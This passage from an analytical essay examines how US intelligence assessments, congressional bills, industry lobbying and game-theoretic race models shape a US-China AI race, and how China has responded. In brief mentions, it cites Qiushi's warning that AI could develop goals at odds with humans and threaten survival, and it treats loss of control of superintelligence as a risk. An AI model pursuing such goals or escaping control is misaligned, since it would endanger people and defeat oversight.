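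The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven sections on AI, seven of which deal with the agencies' own use of AI and its hazards. None of the eleven sets up a crash programme or mentions artificial general intelligence. Senators want a review of how agencies use AI to choose targets for lethal attacks, clear labels on AI output in that work, and notice of any novel use before it begins. They also want the agencies' research arm to study how American intelligence work with AI could cause "inadvertent escalation", a concern that critics of securitization share.

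The House Intelligence Committee's bill sounds more like what the critics expect. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said it had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to the committee, the bill would significantly increase funding for the agencies to use frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, create a chief AI officer for all the agencies, and expand the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. But it would also strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety.

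Outsiders cannot tell how large the increase is. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* points out that the unclassified text gives no further details of the funding. The Senate committee also put its spending decisions in a classified annex, whose schedule of authorised amounts would have the force of law. The public knows little beyond the agencies' total request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program. This makes the provision that most resembles a state programme the hardest to measure. The description suggests that the agencies would buy access to models companies have already built, which is far from a Manhattan Project.

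One Senate provision would tie intelligence assessments to policy more directly than anything the agencies now publish. At least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted any licence to export AI technology, the Director of National Intelligence would have to send the president and the intelligence committees an analysis of the risks. According to the committee's summary, the analysis would cover the risks of granting a licence but not those of refusing one, such as encouraging the buyer's country to make its own chips. Officials could still consider the risks of refusal, but they would not get a matching analysis of them from the intelligence agencies.

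Another section would narrow the agencies' legal mandate by limiting the definition of national intelligence to information about foreign threats, so analysts would have even less reason to study a dangerous model in California. But the NSA's AI centre would have to offer private and academic researchers a place to test models before release, and this testing could catch a fault in any company's model, American or not. The senators don't seem to follow a single theory of where AI danger comes from.

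The 2025 AI Action Plan fits the critics' description much better. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes its first line, that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases, especially by the Defense Department. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) traces the plan to a January 2025 executive order in which Trump set the aim of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance".

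If the president's instructions already mentioned the race, the White House didn't need to learn about it from an assessment while writing the plan. The plan's measures also don't fit securitization theory well. The theory predicts that a government facing a threat to survival will take emergency powers and set aside ordinary rules, but the White House mostly offered to remove rules that apply to private companies.

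### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Intelligence directors don't normally lead such discussions. Seven weeks later, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office until its permanent head won confirmation. Nine days after that, the office issued the encryption statement with CISA and the NSA, one of the agencies Clayton coordinates.

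The United States tries to keep intelligence analysts separate from policymaking so that they can report bad news about policy. This arrangement weakens that separation. If analysts concluded that the administration's agreement with AI companies was failing, or that the administration had exaggerated the race with China, they would be telling Clayton, who is responsible for both the agreement and their agencies. Clayton might welcome such a report and, already reading the secret evidence, could act on it quickly. But the analysts would have a reason to soften the report that they didn't have before October.

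The task force's work so far looks more like business regulation than an emergency response. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, is to lead it alongside Clayton. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is concentrating on using existing law to make the companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

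Just before the announcement, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. That is close to risk-based framing, and rules of this kind are familiar to banks. Clayton used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, so the choice may have had more to do with the person than with the office. A source told Gold that people value Clayton as a competent problem-solver with good instincts.

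It is also hard to find an intelligence warning behind the appointment. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that it came a few days after Trump met the leaders of the largest American AI companies. The more lasting effect may be on the next administration. A future president more hostile to China, with an intelligence director who lacks Clayton's background in regulation, would have a precedent for letting a spy chief set AI policy.

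Congress might limit this somewhat. In August, two months before the appointment, the Senate committee proposed a section stating that the intelligence director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions. If that becomes law, Clayton could chair meetings about an AI company but couldn't use the intelligence director's office to force it to hand over documents. The Federal Trade Commission could force the company to hand them over under its own powers.

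In a December statement quoted by Caputo and colleagues, Clayton spoke about safety and national advantage together, asking the companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world" and calling their cooperation with the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". The reference to "the world" includes humanity in what needs protecting, but the language about commercial leadership and national security would suit a company that wants the government to treat it as a national champion.

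### Contracts and the argument against regulation

Governments can favour a company by buying from it or by exempting it from rules. On buying, Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year before inflation. That is well above the growth rate in Wallace's definition of an arms race, but his definition applies to total military spending, of which the AI request is a very small part.

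The heads of two suppliers had argued publicly for more military spending on AI to counter China. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we" or China and Russia would own AI. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. The timing suggests a link, but military suppliers routinely argue for more spending on their products. To show that the companies won these contracts because they warned about China, someone would have to compare their bids with similar ones that didn't mention China.

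Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The best evidence comes from companies' 2025 comments on the US government's planned AI policy. OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state laws might weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, also citing national security.

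In its submission, Anthropic urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that energy shortages could drive American developers abroad. But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. So a company can use the same national security argument to ask for both fewer rules and more testing, sometimes in one document.

The year 2030 also appears in the intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, published in the same spring as OpenAI's comments. OpenAI and the agencies probably both took the date from the Chinese government, which announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the shared date doesn't show that either borrowed the other's warning.

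Abiri calls the link between AI leadership and national security "a nearly irresistible argument" against serious regulation, but Congress has resisted it at least once. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban never became law. In securitization terms, the supporters named a threat and proposed an unusual measure, which part of their audience accepted, but they couldn't persuade enough of the rest.

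The argument has worked better where a president could act alone. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his advisers defended the decision by pointing to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would hold back its own. This is one of the clearer examples of officials using a rival's threat to justify a policy, although Trump had other reasons to undo Biden's work, and Sacks spoke after Trump had made the decision.

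Abiri argues that sacrificing protections wouldn't bring security even if the race were real. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protections for a lead of months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. This argument is weaker because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. The effects of requiring car makers to design cleaner engines are only limited evidence of how a testing rule would affect an AI laboratory.

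Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describe a similar problem inside the military. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers use talk of an arms race to justify lower safety standards than engineers accept elsewhere. It compares this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging nuclear risks. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept.

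Starr worked during an arms race. If Americans could set strict safety limits for reactors while competing with the Soviet Union, then rivalry alone doesn't force a government to abandon such limits. But Starr's figure was for civilian power stations, while the nuclear weapons programme exposed many people to fallout from tests. Military use of AI may resemble the weapons programme more than the power stations, especially if officials share Hegseth's view that delay is worse than imperfectly aligned AI.

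### Whether companies spread the race story

All this suggests another explanation, that companies promoted the idea of a race because it was good for business, and that the intelligence agencies had little to do with it. A paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth author sets out this explanation most fully. The fourth author also wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper.

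Their evidence is mostly what companies said and what those companies wanted at the time. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win the "AI War". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules on training data.

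Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

This case is awkward for the critics, because the person raising the alarm came from a company and the sceptic came from the government. It suggests, as defenders of intelligence involvement say, that officials who follow a rival closely can recognise an exaggerated claim. But the evidence is one official's recollection, passed on through two publications. Rejecting a sales pitch in private is also much less useful than correcting it in public, and seven years later a congressional commission asked for an American Manhattan Project.

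The strongest part of the industry explanation is that companies use the need to beat China to support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If a threat from China dictated the policy, the companies would probably disagree less about it. Each company seems to choose a policy based on its own interests or beliefs and then explain how that policy would help to beat China.

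Still, the article's account includes many people outside the companies. It traces American fears to China's 2017 plan and mentions an early sponsored article by a defence contractor and a think tank. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. Transformer cites *Wired*'s finding that the key work traced back to a few officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on that commission and had earlier studied risks of human extinction.

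That last detail complicates any explanation based only on profit. Some of the people who wanted to slow China were worried about catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, funded two of the research organisations that influenced them. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. A person can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that China mustn't build it first. Industry interests explain campaigns against regulation better than they explain export controls, which cost some American companies a great deal of money.

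The paper looked for companies talking about China and found plenty of examples, but this method also can't establish how often companies made other arguments or whether the ones about China changed lawmakers' minds. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, companies were using a fear that already existed in Washington. Years of intelligence reports may have helped create that fear, along with trade disputes, spying cases and China's own behaviour.

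The two explanations can both be partly true. An official report might make a threat credible, and a lobbyist might then use that threat to argue for a bill. In the article's examples, however, companies quoted Chinese plans and one another, and none is shown quoting an intelligence assessment. They apparently didn't need one to make their case.

### Measures that came from a warning

A measure can follow an assessment without resulting from it. Linking the two should require at least a document or an official citing the warning as a reason, or a procedure that passes the warning to decision-makers. The measures differ a good deal in how well they meet this standard.

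| Measure | Visible origin | Link to an intelligence warning |
|---|---|---|
| Faster move to new encryption (2026) | Discoveries by AI companies | Strong, through the NSA |
| Secrecy about the weaknesses (2026) | The companies, in consultation with the government | Partial |
| Threat briefings for AI companies (proposed 2026) | Senators' concern about foreign theft and misuse | Probable |
| Intelligence director leading AI policy (2026) | The president, after meeting company leaders | None visible |
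| AI Action Plan (2025) | A presidential order | None visible |
| Chip export controls (2022) | Advisers and officials worried about China and advanced AI | None visible |

The briefings are the best example of an intelligence concern turning into help for particular companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee says that foreign adversaries have used or illicitly acquired American AI for purposes such as propaganda, hacking and weapons design. It wants counterintelligence officials to warn AI developers about spying and sabotage, and it favours faster security clearances, or one-time access to secrets, for leading companies and researchers. The committee receives classified briefings and has probably based its position partly on them, though it doesn't cite any assessment.

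Such help is reasonable, since a stolen frontier model would be dangerous whoever stole it. The strategy would also cover academic and nonprofit researchers. But the companies with clearances would learn things that their smaller competitors and most critics could not, and they would hear mainly about foreign spies. After several years, their leaders might well come to see AI danger as the intelligence agencies do.

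The successes that defenders cite have to meet the same standard. Six months after analysts described human control of machines as essential in the 2026 threat assessment, six companies agreed to audits and internal controls, but no public evidence links the agreement to that statement.

Critics can show from the public record that most of the larger measures followed warnings about AI, but not that the warnings caused them. Classified assessments could provide some of the missing evidence, since presidents and committees read far more than the agencies publish, and an official may have good reason not to mention a secret report. If Congress enacts the Senate's export provision, the connection will be easier to study, because every licence will have an intelligence analysis behind it. The committees, at least, could then compare the analysts' warnings with the government's decisions.

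## How one state's threat assessments can push its rival to race

Even if Washington turns a warning about AI into exceptional measures, the critics' argument holds only if Beijing notices them and responds in kind. Simple mathematical models show how such a response could make AI more dangerous, and how good information about a rival could make it safer. China has clearly reacted to the United States on AI, but mostly to American technology, plans and chip controls. Chinese reactions to anything American intelligence analysts wrote are much harder to find.

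### The security dilemma applied to AI

For AI, the security dilemma could run like this:

1. American analysts report that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, as they did in 2025 and 2026.
2. The US government buys more military AI and stops China from buying the best chips. Its officials see both steps as defensive.
3. Chinese officials can't be sure of that, so they prepare for the worst and speed up their own programmes.
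4. American analysts report the faster Chinese programmes, which look like proof that the first report was right.

This sequence can happen without anyone lying or wanting a war. The third step matters most, and it happens more easily with AI than with many weapons. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains the rivalry through "distinguishability", meaning how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A state can count a rival's battleships, but it can't tell from outside whether the rival's new data centre will run a shopping assistant or help choose targets, and the same model might do both. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

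In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2025) describes something close to a full turn of this cycle. Zeng argues that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground and about the effect of chatbots on ideology and regime security. Beijing regulated generative AI while helping its own developers advance. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States. Neither government needed an intelligence assessment to become alarmed, because anyone with an internet connection could see what the products did. China's response was also only partly competitive. It started by writing rules for its own companies, which suggests that it cared about more than speed.

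### A race between two teams

The security dilemma explains why states might race, but not how much danger the race adds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, offers a model for calculating it. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

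A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's strength. The leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by being more reckless, which means setting its own safety just below s − d. It compares two outcomes:

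- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety level of about s − d, so it can expect a payoff of s − d.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, so it can expect s × (1 − e).

The first payoff is larger whenever s is greater than d/e. So the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. The leader has no reason to go lower, since it already wins at that level. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − d/e, which matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

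| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |

The first two rows show that if threat framing doubles enmity while the lead stays the same, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. If the United States leads, its own hostility still matters, because a leader that didn't mind losing could step aside. But an alarming American report does most of its damage by making China more hostile, so the critics' argument depends on its third link.

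The other rows go slightly beyond the original paper. In the third row, the leader's true lead is 0.2, but its analysts estimate it at 0.1. The leader then cuts safety as much as if enmity had doubled. An assessment can therefore do harm just by misjudging the rival's strength, even if it contains no hostile language. The fourth row could represent chip controls that increase the lead by 50% but also make the rival 50% more hostile. The two effects cancel out, so the controls do not improve safety.

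### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Threat framing affects enmity, while intelligence work also affects what each side knows. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability (including their own), each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. The result also depends on how widely capabilities can vary, since in a field where skill matters a great deal, a team gains relatively little by cutting corners. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

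| Situation | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, maximum enmity (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Weak teams take more risks once they know their own capability, and once teams know each other's, the leader takes more risks whenever its rival is close behind.

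Governments already know a fair amount about their own AI programmes, so the useful comparison for intelligence agencies is between the last two columns. Extra information increases the danger in the first row and reduces it in the second. The paper therefore advises encouraging teams to share what they know where skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private where skill matters a lot or enmity is high. It also acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which is the other way to reduce the danger.

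The model's weakest assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind often succeeds first. The model also ends when one team succeeds, although Arbel and Tokson have good reasons to think that a lead in AI would usually be temporary.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let chance affect who wins the race. They use a quantity called decisiveness to measure how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. At zero the race is a coin toss, and at very high values their results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. They find that when states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety drastically. The drop in competition is the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive.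 In their example with high enmity, knowing each other's capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own until decisiveness reaches about 6, on a scale they plot up to 20.

Their historical cases show the difference. Before October 1957 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave the American one low priority. Sputnik showed everyone how close the race was, and the Americans hurriedly launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, but its neighbours were probably in no position to race anyway. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model's four combinations of secrecy and distance, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

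Decisiveness can change during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and they spent far more to build one quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about fast, certain progress might have the same effect on AI. When they wrote, they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but progress has been much faster than that. If governments now believe the next breakthrough will decide the race, openness about capabilities is riskier than it was.

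For a question about intelligence agencies, this model's weakest assumption is that states receive correct information without having to gather it. States in the model can't spy, bluff or choose to reveal what they have, a limit its authors acknowledge. A real assessment usually informs only one side and may be wrong. So the model supports giving both states accurate information, which is not quite the same as supporting more espionage.

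### Racing only because the other side might

In both models the teams have already entered the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether states should start a race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost everything. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument. They argue that a rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A builder that lost control of the system would be powerless against it, and a builder that kept control would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. If leaders understand all this, they should prefer that nobody builds it.

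Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each state wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would pay whatever the other state did. Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to swap those last two payoffs. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice in every case, which contradicts the text.)

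The payoffs in the example determine how much trust a state needs to hold back. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is greater than one in nine. With these payoffs, verification could be quite poor and still work, as the paper argues.

But the score of 0 for a state that holds back alone is high, given the paper's assumption that states regard being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome scores −50 instead, a state has to be about 86 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The more decisive the military advantage, the more trust cooperation needs, and people who favour racing could fairly use the same model to make their case.

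Whether states race depends heavily on what each believes about the other, and intelligence agencies are responsible for forming those beliefs. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It fears the second danger more, so it builds. If an accurate assessment put the chance of China building it at 5 percent, the United States would not build. But if analysts reported 20 percent when the true figure was 5, they could start a race that neither government wanted.

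The weakest assumption here is that leaders on both sides agree about the danger. An official who sees a 1 percent chance of losing control, and expects to win, isn't in a trust dilemma. Hegseth's remark about the risk of moving too slowly suggests that some senior officials think more like this. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model, has a more hopeful result. In that model, if two states are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state won't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

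States also need to be able to check each other's reassurances. They often reject arms control because inspections strong enough to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would largely avoid this problem, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. The more immediate difficulty is again distinguishability, because satellite images can't show what a data centre's owners are training.

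Simulation games, in which people act out an AI race, offer a little evidence about how leaders might behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues of one such game, in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The explanation given is that, without an earlier treaty, the losers could see the winner's transformative AI as a threat to their existence and feel justified in attacking. If that's right, the worst response to falling behind may be an attack rather than a faster race. But players in a game risk nothing, and its designers decide how powerful the AI can become, so the result can warn us how people might act once they accept the premises of a race but can't be used to estimate how likely war is.

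### What China has reacted to

China also securitizes AI, and much of this is aimed at a domestic audience. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In securitization theory, Beijing is the securitizing actor and these groups are its audience. Rivalry with America strengthened this process but was only one of its causes, since China had long been anxious about its technological weakness and the regime's security. Zeng also thinks securitization may backfire, because techno-nationalism could turn China inward and damage the industry that Beijing wants to build.

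*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* gives more detail about what alarmed Chinese strategists. It covers 140 articles on military AI, published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database, many of them by officers and defence engineers. Ninety mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The writers treat it as both a rival and a model to copy. Most want to catch up with it, and overtaking it is a much less common theme.

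Interest grew rapidly after 2014, when the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese writers understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about how AlphaGo works and how armies might use it. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so during a war. Later in 2016 the White House published two reports on AI policy and research, and in July 2017 China issued a national AI plan that some analysts thought closely resembled them.

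The sample probably exaggerates Chinese enthusiasm. The study selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who doubt that AI matters to armies rarely write those. Two authors, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, were unusual in warning that hasty adoption would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles are public and don't state official policy. The order of events doesn't prove that the American reports caused the Chinese plan, since some of China's AI programmes are older than both.

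Other sources describe further triggers, up to 2026. In *A Reshaped World?*, an article written after ChatGPT appeared and translated by CSIS, scholars at Huaqiao University presented leadership in AI as pivotal to the future distribution of power. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap after Anthropic described its Mythos model as moving closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

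| Event | What kind of thing it was | Chinese reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Third Offset strategy (2014) | Military plan | Strategists call for China to catch up |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Capability | Public shock, and research on military uses |
| White House AI reports (2016) | Policy and research plans | A national AI plan the next year |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Capability | Rules for generative AI, and faster development |
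| Chip controls (from 2022) | Restriction | A stronger push for chips made at home |
| Mythos (2026) | Capability | Efforts to close the gap on self-improving AI |

None of these events is an intelligence assessment. Chinese officials may still pay attention to such assessments, since the researchers weren't looking for reactions to them, and China's intelligence services presumably read the American reports closely. But a rival learns far more from a funded strategy, or a program that beats a champion, than from a sentence in an annual report about China's ambitions. An assessment would more likely influence Beijing indirectly, by helping to bring about measures such as chip controls. That indirect influence depends on the second link, for which the public evidence is weak.

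Chip controls also seem to have pushed Chinese developers towards methods that need less computing power. The simplest version of the critics' argument predicts that they would imitate the American approach instead. The controls can't be the only reason Beijing is trying to make its own chips, since it wanted to do so before 2022.

Chinese statements about the AI race vary a good deal with their audience. At home, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future military balance. The tone for foreign readers is often softer, as in two texts from Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an article from the state-run *China Daily*, urges the leading nations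 to turn competition into cooperation. The other text argues that AI is "not only a competitive technology" and calls for safety to be on the agenda of high-level talks with Washington. Both kinds of statement may be sincere, but an American analyst could support opposite conclusions depending on which kind they quoted.

### Whether China is racing to artificial general intelligence

American policy often depends on a guess about China's aims. According to Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*, people in the industry often argue that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many add that they aren't China experts. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute over whether they are right as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic.

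Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke make the sceptical case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, and that the top leaders haven't made it a national target. The government concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that American companies are racing mainly against one another and using China as the justification.

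On the other side, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal of AGI through eight years of official documents. It begins with a phrase about "general" AI in the 2017 national plan, continues with a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020 and similar programmes in other cities and provinces, and ends with the "AI+" policy of August 2025, which sets targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In this account, frontier research and use across the economy support each other, so a focus on adoption does not show a lack of interest in AGI.

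That last point is a good one, but the documents are less clear than the Jamestown article implies. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that readers could safely take it that way in 2017. The Jamestown article also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi that never uses the term, and it counts targets for using AI agents and models across the economy as targets for AGI.

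Newer evidence has weakened the sceptics' case without establishing the opposite one. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 treats AGI as separate from general-purpose models and calls for the country to "explore pathways" towards it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", noting that AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary and that the government's AI agenda for 2026 still favours concrete deployment. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. This route is slower than automating AI research in software, but it suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips.

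Others who looked at China in 2026 reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machines, though some leaders, such as the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. It reports that four large American companies announced a total of $650 billion in AI spending for the year. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds Chinese officials preoccupied with widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

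The work Chinese laboratories do may matter more than the government's name for it. MiniMax, a company known for its commercial focus, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither called this recursive self-improvement, although most engineers in California would. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

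The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This comes close to a securitizing move with humanity as the referent object, in an outlet that officials take seriously. The warning doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Still, a government that saw AI only as a tool for economic growth would have little reason to let its main theoretical journal print it.

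China is competing hard in AI, and some of its companies are working on the same kind of self-improving systems as American companies. However, there is no public evidence of a national crash programme to reach AGI first. An American assessment that reported both points would be more useful than a yes-or-no judgement on whether China is racing to AGI, because the first is a reason to watch particular laboratories and the second is a reason not to panic.

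### Whether race talk makes itself true

Critics often say, as Arbel and Tokson do, that talk of a race can create one. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* explains how this might happen. American companies and commentators aim their warnings at Washington, but people in Beijing can read them too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the loser of the race would face permanent subjugation, as some of this rhetoric implies, they would logically try to catch up or to stop AI development everywhere. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* makes a similar argument about the fear of falling behind in both countries.

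A self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false and becomes true because people believe it. China's recent movement towards AGI fits the first half of that definition reasonably well. The Wire China argued in September 2025 that China wasn't racing, and six months later AGI was in the Five-Year Plan. But belief in a race isn't the only possible explanation for the change. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's success had already given Chinese leaders new confidence, and they invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster. AI also became much better at programming everywhere, which gave companies a way to make software more cheaply and a reason to adopt AI whether or not they feared America.

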